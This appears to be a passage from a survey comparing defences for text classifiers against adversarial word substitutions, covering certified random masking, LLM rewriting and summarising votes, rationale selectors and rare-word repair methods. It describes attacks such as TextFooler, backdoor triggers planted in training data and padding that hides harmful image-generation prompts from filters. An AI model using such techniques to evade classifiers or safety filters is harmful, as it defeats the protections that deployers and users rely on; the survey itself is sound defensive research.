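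Gietz and Kalita report 84.0% accuracy under attack for MaskPure, compared with 68.6% for RanMASK, but the attacker had little useful feedback in either test. They acknowledge that voting can mislead greedy searches such as TextFooler's and call for attacks that can cope with it. With averaged scores, MaskPure leads the heavily masked RanMASK by only about six points. Even that lead may not come from the defence, because TextFooler left an undefended BERT at 16.5% accuracy in their experiment and 5.6% in RanMASK's. MaskPure's advantage in clean accuracy is clearer, at 95.6% compared with 91.3% for RanMASK.

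On IMDB, MaskPure kept 64.0% accuracy under TextFooler when MaskPure returned only the label. The test used only 100 reviews because longer texts took too much computing time.

The counting argument still works after refilling if the filling model always completes the same masked text in the same way. Copies that hide every changed word then remain identical. Gietz and Kalita report a median of one certified word when 10% to 50% of the words are masked, and two when 60% or 70% are masked. They used RanMASK's method of calculation and apparently repeated its counting error. With 10% masking, any given word is visible in 90% of the copies, so no certificate is possible.

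### Certified masking since 2025

Recent work applies these methods to other kinds of model. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking on models that rank documents by relevance, and certifies the ranking. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies the answers of a large language model that can be accessed only through queries.

CluCERT asks a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and drops the least important ones. It then produces 1,000 versions of what remains, replacing random words with synonyms from a prepared list. A clustering step discards versions whose meaning has changed too much. The language model classifies the rest, and a vote among the results decides the label. The CluCERT paper compares this method with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words. All three used GPT-3.5 and the same word-dropping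 step.

| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Each figure is the average number of changed words that a method certifies. The figures are still small, and CluCERT's guarantee is weaker than RanMASK's in two ways. CluCERT counts changes to the shortened text rather than to the text the attacker submits. Changing one word in the original could alter the importance ranking and so replace several words in the shortened version.

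The synonyms cause the other weakness. A masked word has no effect on the copy, which is why RanMASK's unaffected copies are identical. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker's word can still affect a copy after it has been replaced. CluCERT allows for this by multiplying Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1. A smaller factor gives a larger certified number, so a factor that is too small would overstate the guarantee.

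In direct attacks on Vicuna, an open language model from 2023, TextBugger succeeded in 29.8% of cases on AG News when the defence was CluCERT and 47.1% when it was RanMASK. Clean accuracy was 84.3% with CluCERT and 82.3% with RanMASK, so accuracy under attack was about 59% and 44%. On SST-2, the attack succeeded in 41.3% of cases against CluCERT and 52.3% against RanMASK.

All of these certificates take a lot of computation. CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up a synonym is quicker than generating one with a language model. But it still sends up to 1,000 versions of each text to the classifier, and a company that pays per query would be charged for each version.

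Certified training avoids this repeated sampling. *S-GBT* limits during training how much a network's output can change when its input changes, and has a reported certified accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo, a text classification dataset. Its guarantee holds even if an attacker replaces every word, but only with synonyms from a fixed list, whereas RanMASK's covers any replacement for a few words. So far the method exists only for LSTMs and CNNs, not for models like BERT.

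## Does summarising a text before classifying it help?

Random deletion leaves a classifier with fragments such as "slow start acting is the ending deeply". A summary also shortens the text, but it uses ordinary sentences like those the classifier learned from. *D-NEXUS* (Gupta, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) was an early proposal to use summaries as a defence. Researchers have since turned to large language models, which reword a text as they shorten it. The newer experiments report large gains, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the shortening.

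### Copied sentences and new wording

An extractive summariser scores the sentences of a text and copies out the best ones. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences. The difference matters when an attacker has replaced words with synonyms, as another invented review shows:

> The opening is slow. The acting is superb throughout. I saw it on a wet Tuesday with my brother.

An extractive summariser limited to one sentence would probably pick the second. If an attacker has replaced "superb" with "terrific", the summary reads "The acting is terrific throughout". The attacker's word is now one of five words, compared with one of nineteen in the full review. The summary would leave out any change to the third sentence, but an attacker has little reason to change that sentence.

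An abstractive summariser may summarise both versions of the review in the same words, in which case the attack fails, but it could just as well copy "terrific" into its summary. The two summaries could also be worded quite differently, because one changed word in the input can affect everything a language model writes.

An extractive summariser also needs several sentences to choose from. SST-2 consists of single sentences, and AG News items often have only one or two. Longer texts give the summariser a choice but usually contain more altered words. Suppose an IMDB review has twelve sentences and TextFooler has changed thirteen words, about its average for that dataset. If each changed word is equally likely to be in any sentence, a three-sentence summary has a (9/12)¹³ chance, or about 2%, of avoiding all thirteen. A summariser that prefers sentences with strong opinions would do worse.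 Random sentence sampling worked well on IMDB despite similar odds, but it took a vote over a hundred different selections, whereas an extractive summary is a single selection.

An attacker can also try to mislead the summariser, since it is itself a model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a test that alters the opening sentences of documents and measures how often a summariser then leaves them out.

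### Three rewrites and a vote

In the defence of Jiang and colleagues, the summaries are abstractive, and GPT-4o follows a different prompt for each of its three rewrites of a text:

| Version | What the prompt asks for | What GPT-4o may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Neutral, standard wording without a distinctive style or complicated syntax | Nothing |
| Summary | The main idea and critical details in a neutral, formal tone | Redundant or non-essential information |
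| Back-translation | A translation into another language and back, with only minor changes of phrasing | No key details |

The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label is the final prediction. There is always a majority on SST-2, which has only two labels. On AG News, which has four topics, the three versions can all receive different labels, and Jiang and colleagues then use the summary's label.

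They wrote five candidate prompts for each task and chose among them by trial and error on both ordinary and attacked texts. They do not say whether these texts came from outside the test set. If the texts came from the test set, the published results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

The team attacked BERT and RoBERTa with four methods and then rewrote the altered texts, so this is a fixed attack test. They compared the GPT-4o vote with ATINTER, a rewriting model by Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), and with a version of the vote that uses GPT-2, a much smaller language model, to rewrite the texts. The table gives the accuracy of each system.

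| Dataset and classifier | Attack | No defence | ATINTER | GPT-4o vote | GPT-2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | None | 91.70% | 90.97% | 92.06% | 88.81% |
| | DeepWordBug | 15.52% | 26.35% | 89.53% | 85.92% |
| | PWWS | 12.27% | 24.91% | 81.95% | 76.53% |
| | TextBugger | 27.44% | 41.88% | 88.81% | 80.14% |
| | TextFooler | 4.69% | 24.19% | 79.06% | 74.01% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | None | 94.58% | 93.86% | 92.42% | 88.81% |
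| | DeepWordBug | 32.85% | 43.68% | 87.36% | 78.34% |
| | PWWS | 41.52% | 63.54% | 90.25% | 86.28% |
| | TextBugger | 42.96% | 64.98% | 88.09% | 84.12% |
| | TextFooler | 17.33% | 74.37% | 86.28% | 81.95% |

The GPT-4o vote cut TextFooler's success rate from 94.9% to 14.1% on SST-2 and from 81.7% to 6.6% on AG News. On SST-2 it did best against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, probably because GPT-4o corrects spelling as it rewrites. Against TextFooler, it beat ATINTER by about 55 points on SST-2 but only 12 on AG News. The comparison favours the vote, since ATINTER rewrites each text with one model, while the vote combines three rewrites by a far more capable one.

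A rewriting defence probably cannot do much better than this against TextFooler, because TextFooler sometimes changes a text's meaning, and a faithful rewrite of such a text should receive a different label. The GPT-4o vote restored the correct label for roughly 85% of the SST-2 sentences that TextFooler had flipped. On MR, which has similar sentences, Xu and colleagues' annotators gave 69% of TextFooler's texts their original label. Either the attacked texts in this experiment kept their meaning better than those on MR, or GPT-4o sometimes guessed what the original had said.

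The caption of the paper's main table labels the SST-2 results above as RoBERTa on AG News. This is almost certainly wrong, because the running text and the appendix both give them as results for BERT on SST-2, and the appendix has separate figures for AG News. The fall from 91.7% to 4.7% quoted earlier for AG News therefore belongs to SST-2.

The test set also seems to have been small. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many randomly selected texts they rewrote, but every accuracy in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 277. If that is the sample size, each text accounts for 0.36 percentage points. The improvement on unattacked SST-2 sentences, from 91.70% to 92.06%, then comes from a single sentence, although the team presents it as a sign that rewriting can make a classifier more accurate. On AG News, the vote classified six fewer texts correctly. The small sample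 doesn't cast doubt on the large gains under attack, because the margin of error for the 79.06% accuracy would be about five points either way, far less than the increase from 4.69%.

These figures come from the first version of the paper, from February 2025. Jiang and colleagues revised it that September, and the journal *Machine Intelligence Research* has accepted it.

### Does the shortening itself matter?

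Jiang and colleagues conclude that summarising is the best of the three rewrites under attack, though not always on unattacked texts. They show the separate results only in bar charts, and the differences between the bars may amount to few texts. For example, if the summary and another rewrite led to different outcomes on 30 of 277 texts, and the summary was right on 20 of those, it would lead by 3.6 percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. They saw the same pattern across several classifiers and attacks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if each combination of classifier and attack used different texts.

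The description of the charts also conflicts with the appendix. According to the running text, the attacks cut RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News to below 20%, and each rewrite brought it back above 75%. But in the appendix, only TextFooler cuts it below 20%, and the other three attacks leave it between 33% and 43%. The SST-2 figures fit the description better, so the recovery above 75% for each rewrite may be a result for SST-2 instead.

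Shortening can explain little of the recovery on SST-2, because GPT-4o summarises each sentence on its own and a sentence of about nine words has little to drop. GPT-4o must mostly be rewording such sentences, whichever prompt it follows.

AG News items average about 43 words, so a summariser has more to remove. The paraphrase is the closest to a full-length comparison because its prompt forbids leaving anything out. But Jiang and colleagues do not report how long the paraphrases and summaries were, or how much of the original wording each kept, so the effects of length and wording cannot be separated.

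The back-translation prompt includes a warning against excessive rewording. If even this light rewriting brings accuracy above 75%, most of the attacks must depend on quite specific combinations of words. This fits the earlier finding that further changes to an attacked text often undo the attack, even when nothing is removed. However, GPT-4o may not have translated anything, because the prompt calls for only the final English sentences and the model never has to write out the version in the other language.

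The vote may account for several percentage points of the combined result. If each of three versions had a 75% chance of being labelled correctly, and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time. Real errors overlap because all three versions start from the same altered text, so the benefit would be smaller.

GPT-4o may also be doing part of the classification. It understands text much better than BERT does, and it is prompted to use plain, neutral wording. If it rewrites "the acting is terrific" as "the acting is very good", it has already interpreted the sentence as praise, and BERT only has to recognise an easier phrase. Jiang and colleagues did not test how accurately GPT-4o would have labelled the attacked texts itself, so we cannot tell whether rewriting texts for BERT is better than replacing BERT with GPT-4o.

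The GPT-2 results suggest that the defence does not depend on GPT-4o's understanding. The team collected 10,000 ordinary sentences from the internet, had GPT-4o rewrite them in all three ways, and trained a GPT-2 model on each set of rewrites. The three small models were mostly weaker than GPT-4o on their own, but their vote came within about five points of GPT-4o's against TextFooler on both datasets. They reduced accuracy on unattacked texts by 2.9 points on SST-2 and 5.8 on AG News, which were larger losses than GPT-4o's. A company could run them on its own computers, without sending customers' texts to an outside provider.

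A related defence paraphrases texts instead of summarising them. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues use a large language model for this and train a smaller model to do the same, also aiming to remove attacks and hidden triggers.

Other recent studies of summarising do not test whether summarising the input protects a classifier. *Multilingual sentiment analysis of summarized texts* (2026) compares extractive and abstractive summaries in eight languages to measure how shortening affects ordinary sentiment classification. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (Muhaimin and Mastorakis, 2025) combines filtering with summarising and reports that its system identifies 98.71% of harmful prompts. However, the system summarises research papers about attacks, which it gives to the model as background when a prompt looks malicious. It does not shorten the user's own text, so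 the 98.71% is not evidence for summarising the input. None of these studies compares a summary with a full-length text reworded to the same extent.

### Hidden triggers

Summarising should have a clearer advantage against added text. Jiang and colleagues tested this with backdoor triggers, which they planted through the classifiers' training data. Two of the triggers were added text, the rare word "cf" and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". The other two were a poetic style and a particular sentence structure, which run through the whole text.

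The table shows how often each trigger worked, before and after the GPT-4o vote.

| Trigger | SST-2, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| The word "cf" | 100% → 12.27% | 98.92% → 9.39% |
| "I watch this 3D movie" | 100% → 13.72% | 100% → 2.17% |
| Poetic style | 78.70% → 23.47% | 92.06% → 50.18% |
| Sentence structure | 87.36% → 43.68% | 100% → 3.25% |

After rewriting, the inserted sentence was much less effective on AG News than on SST-2. GPT-4o may be more likely to drop a remark about a 3D film when summarising a business story, where it is plainly out of place, than when summarising a film review, where it could pass for part of the opinion. With ONION, a filter that deletes individual suspicious words, the sentence still worked 95.31% of the time on SST-2 and 72.20% on AG News. Each word of the sentence is ordinary, so a filter that checks words one at a time has little to detect.

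Rewording can also disable these triggers without removing them. The classifier has learned to react to "I watch this 3D movie", but it may not react to a paraphrase such as "I am seeing this film in 3D". The vote results do not distinguish the effect of removal from that of rewording. They are also weak evidence about insertion attacks on an ordinary classifier, where the attacker can choose new padding for every text instead of relying on a fixed phrase.

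The protection harmed these AG News classifiers more than the ordinary one. With the vote, accuracy on texts without triggers fell by 4.3 to 5.4 points on AG News but rose by 1.5 to 3.6 points on SST-2. The rise gives some support to the idea that GPT-4o states a review's opinion more plainly than the original did.

### Harmful requests buried in padding

In *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Cooper, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2024) tested summaries as a defence against padding when detecting inappropriate requests to systems that generate images from text. The attack surrounds a harmful request with a harmless-looking story, which can get it past the filter. The harmful content stays in the text in altered form, so a summary could expose it.

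The team assembled 940 prompts, of which 490 had padding, and held back 235 for the final test. BART, a small language model adapted to summarise chat conversations, and GPT-4o each wrote summaries. GPT-4o received two examples and an instruction to make each summary resemble the prompt before padding, so its task was closer to undoing a known attack than to ordinary summarising.

The team then ran two classifiers on the full prompts and both kinds of summary. One was a small version of BERT, which the team trained separately on each kind of input. The other was GPT-4o, given one acceptable and one inappropriate prompt as examples. The retraining makes the BERT results harder to interpret, because a test of an input filter should change only the classifier's input.

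Cooper and colleagues measured precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reported recall figures are consistent with a test set of 24 harmful prompts. The last two columns give the number of prompts behind each score, estimated from that total.

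| Classifier | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful prompts caught (of 24) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 211) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT | Full prompt | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 22 | 1 |
| Small BERT | BART summary | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 24 | 1 |
| Small BERT | GPT-4o summary | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 24 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Full prompt | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 23 | about 46 |
| GPT-4o | BART summary | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 18 | 4 |
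| GPT-4o | GPT-4o summary | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 19 | 4 |

The study's best result is the small classifier's F1 of 0.98 on BART summaries, compared with 0.94 on full prompts. On these estimates, the improvement comes from catching two more harmful prompts, which could easily be luck.

The way the team built the dataset may also partly explain the high score on full prompts. All the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so a trained classifier could learn to recognise the collection by its style or subject matter. Every harmful prompt also had padding, but about half of the harmless ones did not, so an unpadded prompt in this dataset was always harmless. That would not be true of requests from real users.

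Cooper and colleagues examined which words the small classifier relied on by applying LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision, to a random tenth of the test prompts. Two people then rated the ten most influential words for each prompt as a poor, fair or good explanation of the label. The two sets of summaries made up two-thirds of the material but received 88% of the good ratings. This suggests that the classifier relied on more relevant words when given summaries, though the sample was only about two dozen prompts in each of three versions.

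GPT-4o's F1 rose much more, from 0.49 to 0.81 with its own summaries, but the padding had not hidden the harmful requests from it. It caught 23 of the 24 in the full prompts, and its score was low because it also flagged about 46 harmless prompts. Summarising cut these false alarms to four but raised the number of missed harmful prompts from one to five. Judged by those misses, summarising made this classifier easier to evade.

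## Does choosing which words to keep or remove help?

Some filters select individual words or sentences by an explicit rule, without rewording the text. They either keep the parts that best support an answer or remove the parts that an attacker seems to have changed. These strategies conflict under a word-level attack because it mostly changes the words that decide the label.

### Keeping only the evidence

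A rationale model has two neural networks: a selector that picks out part of the text, called the rationale, and a predictor that chooses the label from that part alone. Researchers developed the design to make classifiers easier to understand, since a person can read the rationale and see which text the label was based on. The selector also acts as an input filter, because the predictor never receives the text it leaves out. But a company can't simply put a selector in front of an existing classifier, because the selector and predictor are trained together.

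Usually nobody has marked which words the selector should pick, so training relies on the correct label for each text. When the predictor gets a label wrong, the error signal passes back through it to the selector and adjusts the score of each word. Training must also enforce sparsity, meaning a low keep fraction, because otherwise the selector could pass on the whole text.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested two ways of enforcing it. In VIB (variational information bottleneck), the selector gives each word or sentence a probability of staying in, and a random draw from these probabilities produces a mask z. Training minimises

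E[−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here z ⊙ x is the text with the unselected parts blanked out. The logarithm makes the total large when the predictor, given only z ⊙ x, assigns the correct label y a low probability. KL measures how far the selector's probabilities p(z | x) are from a target p(z) that matches the desired keep fraction, and β weights that penalty. After training, the model keeps the highest-scoring parts instead of sampling.

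SPECTRA, the other model, solves an optimisation problem to find the best-scoring selection within a fixed budget, without any random draws. The fraction kept in the experiments ranged from 0.1 for beer reviews to 0.7 for SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

The team attacked these models by inserting one sentence at the beginning or end of each text. A string of random words or a random sentence from Wikipedia lowered every model's score by only about one or two points. A sentence written to resemble the text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review, lowered scores far more. The table gives the score on ordinary texts, then the score under this stronger attack. The scores are accuracies, except on SQuAD, where F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

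| Dataset | What the model has to decide | BERT on the full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Whether a passage supports a claim | 90.7 / 77.9 | 87.8 / 82.6 | 84.0 / 76.5 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer about a passage is right | 70.7 / 63.0 | 65.4 / 63.6 | 63.8 / 63.3 |
| SQuAD | Which words of a passage answer a question | 87.2 / 59.1 | 77.1 / 56.5 | 65.5 / 45.5 |
| Beer | Whether a review praises the beer's appearance | 93.8 / 59.5 | 93.8 / 88.0 | 95.4 / 89.7 |
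| Hotel | Whether a review praises the hotel's cleanliness | 99.5 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 59.3 | 94.5 / 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five datasets because their scores fall less under attack, but those scores often start lower than BERT's. Under attack, both rationale models clearly outscore BERT only on the beer reviews. VIB also leads BERT by 4.7 points on FEVER. On MultiRC the gains are below one point, and on SQuAD both rationale models score lower than BERT.

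On the hotel reviews, SPECTRA's accuracy fell almost to 50%, the same as guessing. The team traced the failure to the selector's choice of words. When they inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB's selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time, but it picked "old" or "new" only half the time. The beer selector picked "horrible" or "fabulous" in the tea sentence only 20.5% of the time. A selector trained to judge cleanliness has learned to pick words like "dirty", whatever they describe. With a keep fraction of 0.15, the predictor receives the attacker's adjective with few other words to outweigh it.

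A breakdown of VIB's results on FEVER, with the attack sentence at the beginning, shows how much depends on the selection:

| Selector picked | Share of texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The real evidence only | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both the evidence and the attack | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
| The attack only | 22% | 73.6% |

The selector let the attack sentence through in more than half of the texts. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when that sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

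Training the selector on evidence that people had marked made the model more accurate on ordinary texts, but on FEVER its drop in accuracy under attack grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points. On MultiRC, the selector picked the attack sentence 58.7% of the time with this training and 35.8% without it. A sentence that imitates the evidence can presumably fool a selector that has learned what evidence looks like.

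Chen and colleagues got better results with a simpler remedy. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for picking them. On FEVER, VIB then lost only 0.6 points under attack, and its selector let the attack sentence through in 9% of texts instead of 56%. The remedy worked even though the inserted training sentences were unrelated to the text and the attack sentences imitated it. But the attacks followed fixed recipes and did not use the models' responses. The team avoided gradient-based attacks because they expected these to break every model in the comparison.

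### Attacking the selector itself

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, had full access to the models and used gradients to search for short strings of words that would change the selector's choice without changing the label. They inserted the same five strings, each five words long, into every text in a dataset. One version of the attack steers the selector away from the words it chose before, and another tries to make it choose only the inserted strings.

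Under attack, five kinds of rationale model selected more meaningless words on five datasets. In one beer review, the phrase "yet coincidentally first as given" led the model to select an obviously wrong rationale, though the label stayed correct. Neither a BERT-based selector nor training on human-marked evidence guaranteed protection, and both tended to make the selection easier to disturb.

The attack tries to preserve the label, so these results don't measure lost accuracy. They show that an attacker can influence what reaches the predictor, and an attacker who wanted a wrong label could use the same search to look for one. The label can also stay correct when the selected words make no sense, which is worrying. Zhang and colleagues partly blame a training fault in which the predictor adapts to the poor choices of a half-trained selector, and both networks learn to use meaningless words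 as signals for a label.

None of these experiments replaced words with synonyms. Chen and colleagues left such changes out because a selector can only ignore text, not restore it. Zhang and colleagues describe two studies that did change words. In one, the researchers altered names, places, numbers and other nouns in unimportant parts of the text, which is the easy case for a selector. In the other, they generated adversarial text from synonym tables and trained the selector to mask it out. Unlike the selector in an ordinary rationale model, this one has to detect tampering as well as evidence.

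### Finding altered words and repairing them

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, which looks only for words that an attacker has changed. A BERT-based detector, trained on artificially altered texts, reads the whole text and flags the words it classifies as changed. A repair model then hides each flagged word, reads the two words on either side, and estimates the embedding of the word that belongs there. The word with the closest embedding replaces the flagged one. Zhou and colleagues chose repair over deletion because they expected deletion to leave broken sentences that would confuse the classifier.

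DISP was tested on film reviews with several kinds of character and word changes. The attack made 50 altered versions of each text and, where possible, used one that changed the classifier's answer. This is much weaker than TextFooler's guided search. One kind of change replaced a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding table. The neighbours were not always synonyms. For example, "at its best" became "at its way".

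| Dataset | Clean: BERT | Clean: with DISP | Attacked: BERT | Attacked: with DISP | Altered words found | Flagged words really altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 65.6% | 77.8% | 55% | 48% |
| IMDB | 94.3% | 93.8% | 86.2% | 93.5% | 21% | 20% |

On SST-2, poor detection limited the defence more than poor repair did. When the team restored the original word wherever the detector had flagged an altered one, accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%.

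On IMDB, DISP found only a fifth of the altered words but recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Four out of five words it flagged had not been altered, so replacing those probably accounts for much of the recovery. This fits the earlier finding that almost any further change can push an attacked text back across the decision boundary.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, which is a much simpler sign of tampering. On IMDB, the words that PWWS replaced occurred about 1,000 times each in the training data, averaged on a log scale, while their substitutes occurred about 80 times. The gap remained when the team excluded substitutes that never occurred in the training data.

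Their method, FGWS, reverses this tendency. It takes every word that occurs less often than a set threshold, looks up similar words in a thesaurus and an embedding table, and substitutes the most frequent of these if it is more common than the original. FGWS can also serve as an alarm. If y is the label of the text x as received, and x′ is the version with common words, the system flags the text when

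f(x)_y − f(x′)_y > γ

An unaltered review should get a similar probability in either wording, while an attacked review's predicted label may change. The team used a separate set of texts to set γ so that the method flagged at most 10% of unaltered texts. On the test sets, it flagged 9.3% of unaltered texts for IMDB and 11.4% for SST-2.

In the paper's example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled negative. FGWS changed "impertinent" and "odoriferous" back to "smart" and "sweet". DISP changed the beginning to "the little odoriferous", which was enough to restore the positive label, though with less confidence.

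FGWS also did better than DISP overall. In fixed attack tests with PWWS, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4% on IMDB, compared with 68.7% for DISP. On SST-2, it raised accuracy from 57.4% to 78.2%, compared with 71.0% for DISP. On unaltered texts, FGWS lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2.

An attacker could respond by using only substitutes as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that the attacks became much weaker because fewer substitutes were available. They left open whether FGWS would stop the attacks that still succeeded.

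### Blanking out the rarest words

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses word frequency to choose which words to replace, but it replaces them with blanks instead of synonyms. During training, the method adds blank markers to the front of each text, equal in number to 20% of its words, so that the classifier gets used to blanks without losing any of the text. Before classifying a new text, it blanks out the 20% of words that occur least often in the training data, which gives a keep fraction of about 0.8. Unlike RanMASK, it classifies each text only once.

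The next table gives results for BERT under TextFooler. The last two columns show how well rarity identified the altered words.

| Dataset | Clean: BERT | Clean: Dual Masking | Attacked: BERT | Attacked: Dual Masking | Altered words blanked out | Blanks wasted on unaltered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6% | 91.9% | 4.6% | 63.3% | 69% | 36% |
| AG News | 92.8% | 92.8% | 19.1% | 82.3% | 92% | 19% |
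| IMDB | 91.4% | 91.9% | 10.3% | 76.3% | 89% | 69% |
| MR | 85.7% | 86.0% | 6.5% | 55.2% | 63% | 46% |

A fixed share of 20% suits the short texts, where TextFooler changed 17% to 19% of the words here. On IMDB, TextFooler changed only 7%, so the system blanked out about 30 unaltered words in each review along with 13 altered ones. The clean accuracies are surprisingly good for a method that hides the rarest fifth of the words in every text. On SST-2, FGWS lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by 1.8 points even though it only replaced rare words with synonyms, but its classifier had no special training.

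Detecting altered words more accurately gave better results. When Yang and colleagues used a language model to find suspicious words on AG News, the system blanked out 98.5% of the altered words, and accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 88.7%. An ensemble that averaged the scores of three detectors beat the detector based on word rarity alone in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and beat the language model in 11 of them.

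They also tried the method with Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5, which had to find the suspicious words themselves before classifying the text. Under the TextFooler attack, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 89.9% on AG News and from 78.4% to 84.4% on SST-2, though each test used only 100 texts.

### How much of the gain comes from removing words?

Yang and colleagues also combined different kinds of training with different steps at test time, which makes it possible to separate the effects. These are some of the accuracies under TextFooler:

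| Training | Step at test time | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 4.6% | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Ordinary | Add blanks at the front | 38.9% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary | Blank out the rarest words | 41.7% | 46.2% | 43.7% |
| With added blanks | None | 30.4% | 38.8% | 31.9% |
| With added blanks | Add blanks at the front | 50.9% | 69.8% | 57.9% |
| With added blanks | Blank out random words | 42.8% | 60.7% | 44.7% |
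| With added blanks | Blank out the rarest words and refill them | 52.9% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| With added blanks | Blank out the rarest words | 63.3% | 82.3% | 76.3% |

Choosing the right words to remove helps, but mainly when the classifier has been trained with blanks. For an ordinary classifier, removing the suspicious words was only one to three points better than adding blanks at the front, which removes nothing, so most of the recovery must come from disturbing the attacker's text. For a classifier trained with blanks, removing the rarest words was 12 to 18 points better than adding blanks and at least 20 points better than blanking out words at random.

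Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses lowered the specially trained classifier's accuracy. It raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy on AG News from 46.2% to 57.5% and made little difference to its accuracy on SST-2 and IMDB. Repairing the text, as Zhou and colleagues prefer, may therefore still make sense when retraining is impossible.

The large effect of blanks at the front also suggests that the test used fixed attacks, because an attacker who could query the whole system would search for changes that worked with the blanks in place. The team reports scoring the defences on 1,000 texts that attacks had already altered successfully, which supports this interpretation.

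The Dual Masking paper's claim to beat earlier defences relies mostly on scores taken from the original papers. For example, RanMASK's score of 12.9% on SST-2 matches the figure that Zeng and colleagues obtained by attacking the defended system directly. Dual Masking's score of 63.3% probably comes from an easier test.

### Learning to reverse the attack

ATINTER also tries to undo the attacker's changes, but has no separate detection step. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on a whole training set and saved every intermediate version of each text along with the final one. They then trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to produce the original from any of these versions. The intermediate versions matter because a model trained only on finished attacks might fail to correct a half-finished one. The training data also included unaltered texts paired with themselves,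 so that the model would learn to leave ordinary text alone.

On SST-2, ATINTER, a rewriter from Gupta and colleagues, beat the best earlier defence in the comparison by over four points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. When trained on film reviews and applied to news, it still raised accuracy under attack by more than ten points. In one news story, it changed "bushmeat barter" back to "bushmeat trade". Gupta and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's queries, so their test was harsher than those for DISP and FGWS.

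### When the suspicious word is also the decisive one

The film review from earlier sections shows where the strategies part. After the attack it reads:

> A slow start, but the acting is terrific and the ending is deeply stirring.

Suppose a selector may keep three words, and that "stirring", "deeply" and "terrific" are the three rarest words in the review. The filters might then produce these outputs:

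| Filter | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Keep the three most informative words | slow terrific stirring |
| Blank out the three rarest words | A slow start, but the acting is (blank) and the ending is (blank) (blank). |
| Replace the three rarest words with common synonyms | A slow start, but the acting is great and the ending is very moving. |

As before, the selector passes both of the attacker's words to the predictor. If the predictor gives "terrific" and "stirring" as little weight as the original classifier did, "slow" may now determine the label.

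Masking the attacker's words again removes the praise they carry, so the filter could make the attack succeed even if "terrific" and "stirring" had no effect on the classifier. The word "moving" in the original review might have been common enough for the filter to keep, but the attacker replaced it with a rarer word, which the filter masks.

Repair from context can't reliably fill such a gap either. To replace "terrific", DISP would look at "acting is" and "and the", which fit "dreadful" just as well. Zhou and colleagues report two real failures. In one, the attack misspelled the last word of the review "My reaction in a word: disappointment". DISP replaced it with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive. In the other, DISP changed a misspelled "funny" to "silly", which turned a favourable review negative.

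Replacing the suspicious word with a common synonym works best in this example because it uses the word's meaning. An attacker who wants readers to assign the same label has to choose a substitute that still expresses praise. Masking discards that meaning, whereas FGWS and ATINTER can use it to find a word the classifier handles better. They can still fail if the substitute has several meanings or the most common synonym has a different tone.

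A variant of Dual Masking also supports keeping some of the suspicious words. Yang and colleagues blanked out 60% of them, kept another 30% with a blank in front, and left the remaining 10% alone. Compared with blanking out all of them, this raised average accuracy over the four attacks from 69.1% to 71.4% on SST-2 and from 80.5% to 82.3% on IMDB.

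## What information is lost when a text is shortened?

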